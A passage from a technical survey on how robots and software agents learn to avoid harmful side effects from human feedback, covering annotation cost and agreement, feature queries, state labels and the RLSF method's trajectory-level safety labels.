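Finding the decisive step is also slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours identifying the agent and step responsible for failures in multi-agent systems. They sometimes had to revisit websites to check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it, and they were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs of coding agents with more than 63,000 steps. Its researchers considered purely manual labeling too expensive, so a language model drafted the labels and two people checked them against the complete run.

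*CUARewardBench* (2025) saves effort by having people label only the steps critical to the outcome. It is relatively close to the problem of side effects because its verdict on a run accounts for harmful ones. Its annotators marked bad steps in successful runs and good steps in failed ones, so again, a learner can't safely apply a run's verdict to each of its steps.

### Agreement and missed events

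The percentage of cases in which two annotators agree can be misleading when one answer is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_c$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two annotators who each rejected a random 1% of steps would agree on 98% of them, but kappa would be 0.

Several studies of software agents report this statistic or a similar one. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged whether agents had completed their tasks. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether a web agent achieved the user's goal and scored how well it carried out the parts of the task. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experienced developers identified the agent responsible for a failure and the step where the failure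 began. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts labeled every step of each run, with suggestions from a language model.

| Study | Judgment | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Whole task completed | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Rosset and colleagues | User's goal achieved | 0.53 to 0.57 |
| Rosset and colleagues | Parts of the task carried out well | 0.36 to 0.45 |
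| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Agent responsible | 0.72 |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Step where the failure began | 0.64 |
| *AgentProcessBench* | Quality of each step | 0.77 |

The tasks differ too much to compare results between studies. In both studies that asked a coarser and a finer question about the same runs, people agreed less on the finer one. Picking out a single step to blame can be especially hard. For some runs in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), no two of the three annotators chose the same critical step. The high agreement in *AgentProcessBench* suggests that people may find it easier to judge each step on its merits, which is also closer to what annotators do when they label states.

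Human errors make labels less useful for training. Christiano and colleagues found that on most of the Atari games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of scripted answers or slightly worse, and often only matched the results of using 40% fewer scripted answers. At that rate, 5,500 human answers are about as useful as 3,300 scripted ones. They list labeling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and uneven labeling rates as possible causes.

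Annotators also overlook things. In the study by Rosset and colleagues, annotators judged 106 runs and then saw an automatic checker's verdicts and reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly always from success to failure, because the checker had found a problem they had missed. Some may have just deferred to the checker, but the direction of the changes still fits the dilution model, in which a long run hides a brief harmful event. Rosset and colleagues recommend a separate pass through each run to look for side effects, since criteria written in advance can't anticipate every way an agent might cause them. A human annotator who did this would have to watch each run twice.

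For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 runs of web agents and answer three questions about each: whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it repeated actions in a loop. On a subset of runs, two annotators agreed about success 89.3% of the time, but the paper reports no such figure for side effects. When a small language model answered the side-effect question, the experts had flagged only about 7% of the runs it flagged. Without knowing how often the experts would agree with each other about side effects, it is hard to tell how much of this disagreement is due to model error.

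### Assumed costs in side-effect studies

The studies of side-effect penalties described so far assume, rather than measure, annotation effort in their main experiments. Anand and colleagues use preset units and Chirra and colleagues count queries, but neither measure shows how many minutes a person would need.

Assigning the same effort to every question also leaves out the time saved by asking several questions about one scene. If every state label counts as one unit, four labels count as four units whether or not they share a scene, although in the earlier example they take 8 seconds on one scene and 20 seconds on separate scenes. Experimenters could estimate the deciding time $D$ and the fixed time $F$ with a short pilot in which some scenes come with one question and others with four. The difference in average time per scene, divided by three, gives $D$, and subtracting $D$ from the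 average time for a single-question scene gives $F$.

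## Labels on features, states and actions

One answer about a feature can apply to many steps, but a house has far more features than anyone would want to answer questions about, and most don't affect the robot's task.

### Which features need a question

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of an environment into three groups. The agent may change *free* features, such as its own position, and must leave *locked* features alone. It doesn't know whether the user minds changes to *unknown* features, so it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. The agent follows the best policy for its task among those that change only free features.

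Asking about a feature is pointless if the robot would leave it alone whatever the owner said. Suppose the robot in the vase room has four unknown features: whether the rug is clean, where a chair stands, whether a door is closed, and whether the vase is intact. Five routes lead to the goal:

| Route | Moves | Unknown feature it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | 20 | Rug |
| Past the chair | 24 | Chair |
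| Along the wall | 30 | None |
| Through the door | 34 | Door |
| Through the corner with the vase | 36 | Vase |

To find the features worth asking about, the robot first plans as if all four were free, and finds a route across the rug. It then plans with the rug locked, and the new route goes past the chair. When the rug and chair are both locked, the route follows the wall. No other set of locked features produces a new route, so the search stops. The robot doesn't need to ask about the door or the vase, because following the wall would be better even if it were allowed to open the door or break the vase.

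The owner could answer the four questions in 16 ways, but only three routes can be best. The robot should ask about the rug first, and about the chair only if the rug is locked. If each is equally likely to be free or locked, the robot asks 1.5 questions on average instead of four. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a robot must reach a switch in a room with a carpet, doors and boxes. Four features are worth asking about, and their algorithm plans for only 5 of the 16 subsets of these features.

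Some owners will put up with only one interruption. For them, the robot chooses a single question about at most $k$ features, and picks the one with the smallest *maximum regret*:

$$\mathrm{MR}(Q) = \max_{Q',\,F}\big[u(Q',F) - u(Q,F)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of features that are really free, $u(Q,F)$ is the value of the best safe policy once the owner has answered question $Q$, and $Q'$ is any other question about $k$ features. Suppose the robot may ask about one feature. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is a locked rug and a free chair. The robot then takes 30 moves instead of the 24 it could have taken after asking about the chair, so its regret is 6. If it asks about the chair, the worst case is a free rug and a locked chair, with a regret of 10, so the robot asks about the rug.

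This criterion doesn't require an estimate of how likely the owner is to say yes, but it can be a poor guide when such an estimate exists. If the rug has a 10% chance of being free and the chair a 50% chance, asking about the rug saves 1 move on average and asking about the chair saves 3.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials in which the robot didn't know which of ten carpets it was allowed to dirty. Their algorithm found the same questions as an exhaustive search, in less time. A greedy method often did as well when the question covered very few carpets, but did worse when it covered four of the ten.

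### When no safe route is known

The route along the wall was a safe fallback for the robot. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that has no known safe route. The robot must reach its goal, so it can't just stand still. It has an estimate of how likely each feature is to be free, and it asks about one feature at a time until it finds a route that changes only free features or proves that no such route exists.

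Their worked example also has four unknown features, and the robot has two possible routes. To put it in terms of household objects, both routes go through a closed door, and then one crosses a rug while the other pushes a chair aside. The fourth feature, a vase, is on neither route. The door has a 50% chance of being free, and the rug and the chair each have a 60% chance.

If the robot asks about the door first, half the time the answer is no and one question has proved that the task is impossible. Otherwise it asks about the rug, and asks about the chair only if the rug is locked. The expected number of questions is

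$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 3) = 1.7$$

A robot can pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask first about the feature on it that is most likely to be free. It then starts with the rug or the chair and needs 2.24 questions on average.

To find good questions in larger problems, Zhang and colleagues have the robot keep two lists. The first list contains the set of features that each route changes, which in this example are {door, rug} and {door, chair}. If every set in it contains a locked feature, no safe route exists. The second list contains the smallest sets of features that would block every route if locked, which are {door} and {rug, chair}. If every set in it contains a free feature, a safe route exists. The robot scores a question by the fraction of a list that the answer is expected to settle. The door scores $0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{2}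 = 0.75$, because a free door settles one of the two blocking sets and a locked door settles both routes. The rug and the chair score 0.5 each.

The score can favor the wrong first question when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the door has a 90% chance of being free and the rug and chair only 10% each, the door still scores highest, but starting with it takes an average of 2.71 questions. Starting with the rug and then the chair takes an average of 2.09, because the robot will probably prove that no safe route exists. A second scoring rule, which estimates how many questions remain after each answer, chooses the better order in this case but takes somewhat longer to compute.

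The experiments simulated both the rooms and the users. In rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules came close to the smallest possible number of questions, and all the methods tested averaged fewer than four. With 14 carpets, computing each optimal question took 41 seconds. In rooms with 40 carpets, where an exact solution was infeasible, the methods averaged fewer than ten questions.

### Asking which feature mattered

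Owners may find it hard to answer questions about features in the abstract, so another approach is to show them examples and ask what made the difference. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had people compare two trajectories of a simulated car and then say which of seven features, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible for their preference.

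The extra answer separates causes that a comparison leaves tangled. Suppose one run through the vase room takes five more moves than another but avoids both breaking a vase and scuffing a rug. An owner who prefers the longer run reveals that the vase and the rug together outweigh five moves. If the owner names the vase as the reason, the robot also learns that the vase matters more than the rug. In the model that Basu and colleagues use, the probability that someone names feature $f$ is

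$$P(f) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\theta_f\,|\Delta\Phi_f|\big)$$

where $\theta_f$ is the importance of the feature, $\Delta\Phi_f$ is how much the two trajectories differ in it, and a higher $\beta$ means that people make fewer mistakes.

Ten students each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with the feature question. They then watched cars drive according to what the learner had inferred from each set, and chose the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time. They agreed that the feature questions were useful (5.8 out of 7) and said they were willing to do the extra work. Basu and colleagues did not report how long that work took, so we know feature questions improved learning per query but not whether they improved it per minute.

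The feature question also seemed to improve the comparisons. In a pilot study, the estimated $\beta$ for comparisons rose from 1.6 to 5.65. At the higher value, people choose a trajectory that is better by 0.5 on the model's reward scale 94% of the time, instead of 69%. Part of the difference may come from which trajectories people compared, because the algorithm that asks about features tends to choose pairs that differ in only a few features, and these may be easier to compare.

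Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, measured annotator effort. They split 36 people into three equal groups and asked each person 30 questions about pairs of mushrooms with six features, such as color and smell. The first group only chose the better mushroom. The second also compared the pair on individual features. The third group also made these feature comparisons and described in words which features mattered.

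The second group took significantly longer, found the task harder and was more frustrated than the people who only chose. The third group did not differ significantly from the people who only chose on any of these measures, which is odd because its members also had to write a description. With 12 people per group, this could be due to chance differences between the groups, and a nonsignificant difference doesn't establish that the descriptions took no extra time. The participants were also following preferences given to them by the experimenters, which may be easier to explain than their own.

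The descriptions were useful because the learner treated any feature the person left out as irrelevant to that choice. It could then swap the values of the omitted features between the two mushrooms and keep the person's answer. If the mushrooms differ in all six features and the person mentions two, it can swap the other four in $2^4 = 16$ ways, so one answer yields 16 training examples. Reward models trained on this data were more accurate than models trained on the same number of plain comparisons, especially when only one feature mattered.

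However, an owner's silence about a feature can mislead the learner. If both runs through the vase room stay on hard floor, the owner has no reason to mention carpet. Peng and colleagues guard against this by swapping only values that appear in the pair, so the learner infers nothing about surfaces from two runs on the same surface. An owner who forgets to mention something that mattered would still produce up to 16 misleading examples.

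### Teaching the robot a new feature

All these questions refer to features that the robot already represents. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) let a robot arm detect when a feature is missing. When a person pushes the arm off its path, the robot estimates how well its existing features explain the push. If they explain it poorly, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

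The person does this with *feature traces*, short movements that start where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach the robot not to carry a cup over a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and guides it away, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions. The robot assumes that the feature weakens along the way, so every pair of states in a trace becomes a comparison. A trace of 39 states, the average length in one experiment, gives 741 pairs, so ten such traces give 7,410. Another 90 come from assuming that the feature is equally strong at the start of every trace and equally weak at the end. The person makes only ten movements to produce these 7,500 comparisons, but the comparisons overlap heavily and so carry much less information than 7,500 separate answers.

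Twelve people taught three features to a simulated robot arm, using ten traces for each. The errors in their features were much closer to an expert's than to an untrained model's. Rewards built on these features were also more accurate than rewards learned entirely from an expert's demonstrations. All 12 people had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters told them which feature to teach, so the study doesn't show whether an owner annoyed by a robot could work out which feature it was missing. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn every feature separately before learning how to combine them.

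Traces suit features that change gradually, such as the distance to a vase. A vase breaks all at once, and Bobu and colleagues expect people to find abrupt features like this cumbersome to teach with traces. Labels on individual actions are a more natural way to teach such features.

### From verdicts on actions to penalties

Zhang and colleagues' agents treat unknown features as locked, so if they never ask about a feature, they may take longer but can't cause harm. Agents that learn from state labels often start from the opposite assumption. The robot in Anand and Saisubramanian's simulations treats every action as acceptable until a label indicates otherwise, so it may keep breaking a vase that nobody has told it about.

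Suppose this robot is next to a vase on hard floor and plans to move right, into the vase. Its other three moves are harmless. The owner's response can produce quite different labels depending on the type of feedback:

- *Approval*: the robot asks whether it may move right, and the owner says no. It records one label, which is correct.
- *Correction*: the owner stops the robot and sends it up instead. It records up as acceptable and all three other moves as unacceptable, so two of its four labels are wrong.
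- *Demonstration*: the owner shows the robot a route that goes up at this point. The robot compares this with its own plan and records moving right as unacceptable. It would do the same in an empty part of the room, where the owner might have gone up for no particular reason.

Rankings create errors more often. Anand and Saisubramanian's robot offers two actions, accepts the one that the person picks as safer, and marks the other as unacceptable. If both are equally safe, the person picks at random. In a room where 1 action in 100 is harmful, about 98% of random pairs contain two harmless actions, and one of the two would be wrongly marked as unacceptable, so nearly half of all labels would be wrong. They also tested labels from eye movements, where an action is marked as acceptable if it leads toward where the person is looking. A collision with a vase would therefore be marked as acceptable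 if the owner were staring at the vase in alarm.

The robot must then extend its labels to states that nobody has labeled. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees that each split the examples by their features. Each tree predicts a penalty, and the robot uses the average. Anand and Saisubramanian instead train their forest to predict a class (acceptable, mild or severe) and then convert each class to a fixed penalty.

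Either method can tolerate some wrong labels. Suppose the forest's input for each move is the square it enters, and the owner makes one correction in a 70-step run. Moves into empty squares then have 70 correct labels and 2 wrong ones. A forest that predicts classes would classify these moves as acceptable, while one that predicts penalties would assign each a penalty of about 0.3 if every rejection counts as 10.

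The penalty for an acceptable action can determine whether the robot avoids a side effect. In an early workshop paper, *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) set it to 1 instead of 0, which doubles the cost of every harmless move. A detour of six extra moves around a vase on hard floor then costs 14 instead of 7, while driving through still costs 11, so the robot breaks the vase. The later version of the method uses 0.

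In the method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the agent first works out the best it can do at its task, then minimizes the penalty among policies that fall short of this by no more than a set amount, called the *slack*. If the fastest route takes 20 moves and the fastest harmless route takes 32, the smallest slack that allows the agent to avoid harm is 12. Doubling every penalty would change nothing, since the agent compares harms only with each other and never with moves. Someone still has to decide how much delay is tolerable, but the owner no longer has to say how many extra moves the agent should take to avoid breaking a vase.

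### How approvals, corrections and demonstrations compare

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared five types of human feedback in simulation, using a robot that pushes a box across a room with rugs and a car that can splash pedestrians. Each world was a grid of 15 by 15 squares, with a penalty of 5 for mild harm and 10 for severe harm. The types of feedback differ both in what they record and in which states they cover:

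| Feedback | What the robot records | Which states it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty | The true penalty for a random action | The whole environment |
| Strict approval | The maximum penalty for any harmful action | The whole environment |
| Lenient approval | The maximum penalty for severe harm, nothing for mild harm | The whole environment |
| Correction | The maximum penalty for every action except the replacement | The robot's current route |
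| Demonstration | The maximum penalty wherever the robot's plan differs | The person's route |

Corrections needed the fewest samples. Exact penalties and strict approvals also reduced harm significantly with 500 samples. Lenient approvals did worse because the agent never learned about mild harm. Demonstrations were better than no feedback but did not always prevent harm, even with larger budgets of up to 7,000 queries.

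The ranking changed when the box-pushing robot could not avoid some harm. Strict approvals then did worse, because a robot that gives every harm the maximum penalty can't choose the milder one. Demonstrations caught up with the other types. No people took part, but at the assumed 5 seconds per state label, 500 approvals would take about 42 minutes and 7,000 nearly ten hours.

Counting samples favors corrections, because it leaves out the time the person spends watching the robot when there is nothing to correct. Corrections may still be faster. At one step per second, watching a 70-step run and occasionally stepping in takes about 75 seconds, and in that time the person could label 15 random states. If 1 action in 100 is harmful, the run contains 0.7 harmful actions on average and the 15 labels only 0.15. Corrections would therefore find harm almost five times as fast, provided that the person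 notices it in time.

Corrections cover a limited set of states, so when the robot learns to avoid one vase and takes a new route, it may meet objects there that the owner has never seen it approach. Demonstrations have the same weakness if the robot leaves the demonstrated path. Random approvals avoid this problem, but many concern places where the robot would never go. Saisubramanian and colleagues also let the agent explore on its own in a simulator that reports penalties. Exploration covered the fewest states, mostly around the usual route, but it worked well because those were often the states that mattered.

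In Anand and Saisubramanian's simulations, corrections again reduced harm with the least feedback, while approvals needed more samples. Adding severity to approvals made little difference on average. Approvals and rankings worked much better when combined with corrections.

### How features reduce the number of state labels

A room of 15 by 15 squares with four possible moves from each has 900 combinations of position and move. A learner that treated each one separately would need 900 labels, which would take 75 minutes at 5 seconds each. Anand and Saisubramanian train their forest for the vase room on only two features: whether a vase is present and whether the floor has carpet. Only three combinations of these features occur, so three labels could cover the whole room.

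Finding those three labels by random sampling takes many queries. If 1 move in 100 encounters a vase and half the vases are on carpet, a learner that picks moves at random needs 100 labels on average to find its first vase, and another 200 to find one on the other surface. Labeling these moves takes 25 minutes, most of it spent approving moves across empty floor. Anand and Saisubramanian avoid most of this labeling by grouping states according to their features and asking about every group. A learner could also ask about states where its candidate models make different predictions.

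Each additional yes-or-no feature can double the number of combinations, even if the feature is irrelevant. Ten features give up to 1,024 combinations, more than the 900 pairs of position and move they were meant to summarize. If the owner can identify the only two features that matter, four combinations remain. Feature questions therefore work well with state labels, because the questions reduce the number of cases and the labels determine what to do in each.

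### When a feature is missing

Leaving out a feature that matters makes correct labels contradict each other. Suppose the robot can see vases but not carpet, and the owner rates a breakage as mild (a penalty of 5) on carpet and severe (10) elsewhere. If both cases are equally common, a forest that averages penalties predicts 7.5 for every vase. The robot then makes a six-move detour even around vases on carpet, where the true penalty doesn't justify it.

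Suppose instead that the robot can see carpet but not vases. Then 99 in 100 labels mark moves as acceptable, and the rest mark moves that look identical to the robot as harmful. The average penalty is at most 0.1 per move, and it is the same whether or not there is a vase ahead. More labels would only make the robot more confident in this average, which doesn't help it avoid vases.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the effect by hiding features from their agents. The box-pushing robot could no longer detect what surface it was on, and the car could detect its own speed but not nearby puddles or pedestrians. Both became worse at avoiding harm. The car could still protect pedestrians by driving slowly everywhere. In this simulation, a slow move counts 2 against the car and a fast one counts 1, while splashing through a puddle at speed has a penalty of 5 if nobody is near. Slowing down everywhere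 would therefore be worthwhile only if more than 20% of squares had puddles, or more than 10% if a pedestrian were always close by.

Contradictory labels can also come from careless annotators, and that problem needs a different remedy. Asking about the same scene again may help identify the cause. A careless annotator will sometimes change their answer. An attentive annotator who relies on a feature the robot can't see will give the same answer for that scene, but a different one for another scene that looks identical to the robot. In that case, the robot could show the annotator both scenes and ask what distinguishes them, or ask for feature traces.

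### When the answer depends on context

A question about a feature can also be too broad. Suppose the robot asks whether it may touch the vase. The vase wobbles on hard floor but stands firmly on carpet, where the robot could brush past it without harm. An owner thinking of the hard floor says no, and the robot makes a detour around the vase on both surfaces. If the only way to the goal is a narrow carpeted passage with the vase in it, the robot reports that it can't do the task safely. An owner thinking of the carpet might say yes, which is worse because the robot could then knock the vase over on hard floor.

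Zhang and colleagues recognize this problem in their 2018 paper. A user might allow the robot to leave interior doors open only while the outside doors are closed, or to open a door only if the robot closes it again. They suggest adding questions about such conditions, such as whether the robot may change a door temporarily. But if the right answer about a vase depends on three yes-or-no conditions, one question becomes eight, and each describes a situation in nearly as much detail as a state label does. Planning also becomes harder, and in the worst case the robot has to consider as many combinations as there are states. A cautious rule, such as always closing doors again, takes less effort but makes the robot do some unnecessary work.

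Saisubramanian and colleagues object that an agent is of little use where some harm is unavoidable if it stops whenever every route changes a locked feature. State labels that distinguish mild from severe harm let the agent finish its task by the least harmful route. An owner would probably want the agent to stop to protect an irreplaceable vase, but probably not to protect a rug that needs cleaning anyway.

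State labels can still miss harm that builds up over several steps. Each nudge that moves a chair a few centimeters may be acceptable, even if twenty nudges leave the chair blocking a doorway. The learning method of Saisubramanian and colleagues can't represent such harm unless the total penalty can be divided among individual actions. An owner who sees the blocked doorway can easily reject the whole run, but might not be able to point to a single nudge that was wrong.

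## Learning a penalty from verdicts on whole trajectories

When an owner rejects a run because a chair now blocks the doorway, the robot still needs a penalty for each step so that it can plan a better route. The learner has to compare many runs to work out which steps to penalize.

Suppose the robot crosses a rug in two runs. In one it also breaks a vase, and the owner rejects the run. In the other it breaks nothing, and the owner accepts. The second verdict clears the rug, so the vase must explain the first. To do this kind of reasoning on a large scale, a learner can estimate $p_t$, the probability that step $t$ is safe, and multiply the estimates for all $L$ steps of a run:

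$$P(\text{accepted}) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p_t$$

Training then adjusts the estimates to maximize the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the annotator's actual verdicts given those estimates. Each accepted run adds $\log P$ to the log-likelihood, and each rejected run adds $\log(1-P)$. In the example, the likelihood is highest when the estimate is 1 for the rug and 0 for the vase.

On long runs this calculation becomes unstable. An untrained learner might give every step a 50% chance of being safe. The product is then about $10^{-21}$ for 70 steps and $10^{-301}$ for 1,000, and a computer working in single precision rounds the second figure to zero. The learner already predicts rejection with near certainty, so a rejection barely changes its estimates. Conversely, if the estimates are all close to 1 and the owner rejects the run, $1-P$ is close to zero, where its logarithm changes steeply.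 When Chirra and colleagues tried to train on whole trajectories in this way, the gradients, which set the size and direction of each update, quickly vanished or exploded. Low and colleagues later returned to the likelihood, but they add up logarithms and put a lower limit on each one.

### Copying the verdict onto every step

Chirra and colleagues' own method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), changes the expression used for rejected segments. It replaces $1-\prod p_t$, the probability that at least one step is unsafe, with $\prod (1-p_t)$, the probability that every step is unsafe. The logarithm of the new expression is a sum over steps, so the problem becomes ordinary classification. Each step is labeled with the verdict on its segment, and a neural network learns to predict these labels from the state and action. The labels are always correct for harmful steps, but some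 are wrong for harmless steps, which occur in both accepted and rejected segments.

The best estimate under this rule is the share of a step's appearances that fell in accepted segments:

$$\hat{p}(s,a) = \frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a) + d_b(s,a)}$$

Here $d_g$ and $d_b$ measure how often action $a$ in state $s$ appears in accepted and rejected segments, respectively. RLSF gives the step a cost of 1 if the estimate is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

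Suppose the robot makes 20 runs through the vase room and the owner gives one verdict on each. Ten runs pass through a harmless spot beside the vase, and in seven of those the robot then hits the vase. The other ten runs stay well away, and the owner accepts them all.

| Step | Accepted runs | Rejected runs | Estimate | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving into the vase | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
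| Passing through the spot beside it | 3 | 7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Crossing the open floor | 13 | 7 | 0.65 | 0 |

The learner correctly penalizes driving into the vase, but it also penalizes the harmless spot. It would not make this mistake with the original likelihood, because the three accepted runs show that the spot is safe and the collisions explain all seven rejections.

Chirra and colleagues prove that their replacement loss is never smaller than the likelihood loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the likelihood loss. That bound can be far above the likelihood loss itself. If a learner correctly locates the breakage in a rejected 70-step run, giving that step a 1% chance of being safe and each of the others 99%, the likelihood loss is 0.005, which is almost perfect. The replacement loss is about 318, because the learner rated the other 69 steps as safe. Only accepted runs that contain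 the same steps can outweigh this pressure to treat them as harmful.

### Why the errors lean toward caution

For any policy, the learned cost exceeds the true cost by the expected number of visits to wrongly penalized harmless steps, with later visits discounted. The learned cost is never lower than the true cost, because harmful steps never appear in accepted segments and so always receive a cost of 1. Chirra and colleagues conclude that a policy that keeps the learned cost within the threshold also keeps the true cost within it.

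This guarantee depends on consistent labels. If the owner overlooks two of the seven collisions, the estimate for driving into the vase rises from 0 to 0.29. The learner still penalizes it, but wouldn't if the owner overlooked four. The guarantee also requires the labeled data to include every state and action, because the estimate for a step that never appears is zero divided by zero. In practice, a neural network estimates the missing values by generalizing from similar steps, and the proof doesn't cover its mistakes.

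A penalty can satisfy the guarantee and still be useless. If the learner penalizes every step, no policy meets a threshold of zero, so the guarantee covers no policy. The vase room comes close to this when harmful steps are independent and make up 1% of the total. A harmless step then appears in an accepted run only if the other 69 steps are also harmless, which has probability $0.99^{69}$, or 0.4998. With unlimited data, RLSF would estimate just under one half for every harmless step and penalize the whole room. This happens at almost exactly the run length where a verdict carries the most information. With ten-step segments, the estimate for harmless steps would be 0.91.

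Chirra and colleagues expect the bias to shrink with shorter segments or more data. But more data helps only if the robot's behavior changes. If the robot kept hitting the vase in seven out of ten approaches, the estimate for the spot beside it would still be 0.3 after 10,000 runs. Single-step labels avoid this bias because a harmless step never shares a label with a harmful one.

The penalty can also prevent the robot from collecting the data that would correct it. Four more accepted runs through the spot would raise its estimate to 0.5 and remove the penalty, but a robot that avoids the spot will never make them. If a penalty is too low, the robot keeps visiting the harmful place and the annotator keeps rejecting the runs, which provides the data to correct it. Chirra and colleagues suggest the avoidance loop as one reason their agents became overly cautious when the learner kept only the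 most recent 100,000 steps of feedback, or about two rounds of data collection. Another is that the learner forgot earlier verdicts.

### Results on simulated robots

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks and three driving scenarios. They used a script with access to the true cost to give all the verdicts, and left experiments with people to future work. The learner requested verdicts only on trajectories that contained enough unfamiliar states.

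In the Circle tasks, a robot circles an area and must stay between two boundaries. The pendulum and swimmer tasks also limit position, while HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d limit the speed of simulated legged robots. In the Goal and Push tasks, a robot must avoid obstacles while moving to a target or pushing a block to it. The table compares RLSF, averaged over six training runs, with the best training run of an agent that knew the true cost. Harm is the percentage of steps that violate the limit for the first seven tasks and the total cost per run for the last four.

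| Task | Steps per label | Runs labeled | Return (RLSF / known cost) | Harm (RLSF / known cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 | 890 | 36.4 / 45.3 | 1.9% / 0.4% |
| Car Circle | 500 | 1,063 | 9.4 / 14.3 | 0.5% / 0.8% |
| Biased Pendulum | 1,000 | 3,939 | 721 / 717 | 0% / 0% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 1,000 | 647 | 16.1 / 22.6 | 0.01% / 3.9% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 4,113 | 2,113 / 2,787 | 0.06% / 0.4% |
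| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,925 | 1,409 / 1,705 | 0.3% / 0.2% |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 4,170 | 2,783 / 2,947 | 0.05% / 0.2% |
| Point Goal | 1 | 7,892 | 24.7 / 26.2 | 35.1 / 34.2 (limit 40) |
| Car Goal | 1 | 3,867 | 24.3 / 27.4 | 41.3 / 41.7 (limit 40) |
| Point Push | 1 | 6,409 | 2.7 / 6.0 | 30.5 / 26.1 (limit 35) |
| Car Push | 1 | 3,368 | 1.5 / 3.1 | 27.7 / 20.5 (limit 35) |

RLSF earned at least three-quarters of the return of an agent given the cost in seven of the 11 tasks, and on the pendulum task Chirra and colleagues report that it earned slightly more than that agent, with no violations. With one label per trajectory, RLSF kept violations below 1% of steps on every task except Point Circle. It also did better overall than two methods that imitate acceptable trajectories and avoid unacceptable ones without estimating a cost for each step. On Point Circle, one of these methods earned about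 the same return as RLSF but violated the limit on 11.4% of steps, even though it received a verdict on every trajectory it produced.

In the driving scenarios, RLSF was about as safe as an agent that knew the true cost and much safer than one that only maximized its task reward.

Low and colleagues later ran RLSF on eight tasks with a permitted cost of 25 per run. Its average cost was below 6 on five of them, which is consistent with a penalty that errs toward caution. On one of the car tasks, its cost averaged 33.8 and varied widely between training runs, so the guarantee did not ensure safety in practice.

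### Loosening the threshold and reusing the penalty

A designer who knew the size of the bias could add it to the threshold to undo the excess caution. Since the bias is unknown, Chirra and colleagues tried adding a constant to the threshold on Car Circle, where RLSF had earned only 65% of the return of the agent that knew the cost. This improved performance, and larger constants improved it more. But the safety guarantee holds only if the constant is no larger than the bias, so a designer who chooses the constant by looking at returns could easily make it too large.

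The bias also depends on the policy. Suppose the owner of the vase room accepts no breakages, and the designer raises the threshold from 0 to 1 so that the robot can pass through the harmless spot. The learned penalty is 1 for that spot and 1 for driving into the vase. If the robot can reach the vase without passing through the spot, it could break the vase and stay within the new threshold. Raising the threshold doesn't correct the penalty on the harmless spot, which made the robot too cautious.

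The learned penalty can also work for a different robot. Chirra and colleagues trained it with a simple robot called Point and then used it, without any new labels, to train a four-legged one called Doggo. To allow this, they left Point's speed and acceleration out of the penalty's inputs and kept only information about the surroundings. On the Circle task, Doggo earned a return of 2.00 and violated the limit on 0.18% of steps, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% when it trained with the true cost. On the Goal task, its return was 1.20 and its cost 37.3, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 with the true cost. These are averages over only three training runs, but they suggest that one set of labels could serve several robots if they work in similar surroundings.

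### Tasks that needed labels on single steps

RLSF used trajectory labels on only seven of the 11 benchmark tasks. For Goal, Push and all the driving scenarios, the script labeled every step of each selected run. Point Goal needed about 7.9 million of these labels, which would take a person nearly 11,000 hours at the 5 seconds per state label assumed earlier. Walker2d needed 4,170 verdicts, or about 70 hours if watching and judging each run took a minute.

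The Goal and Push tasks contain small obstacles that the robot touches only briefly, so most steps in a rejected 1,000-step run are harmless. When Chirra and colleagues tried longer segments on Point Goal, the learner overestimated costs far more than on Point Circle, and performance dropped significantly. In the Circle tasks, the unsafe area is a broad region beyond a line, so it is easier to tell apart from harmless places.

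Another difficulty is that Goal and Push allow a cost of 35 or 40 per run, and even the agents that knew the true cost averaged between 20 and 42. Since one unsafe step makes a segment unsafe, an annotator would probably reject nearly all of these runs, including those within the limit. Trajectory labels would then remain uninformative even once the robot was as safe as the designer required. All seven tasks with trajectory labels had a threshold of zero.

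Learning was difficult in the driving scenarios because the untrained policy was unsafe. If every trajectory is rejected, the learner cannot identify which steps were harmless. Starting from a cautious policy that already completes some acceptable trajectories might help, but the agent would then collect little evidence about the objects it avoids.

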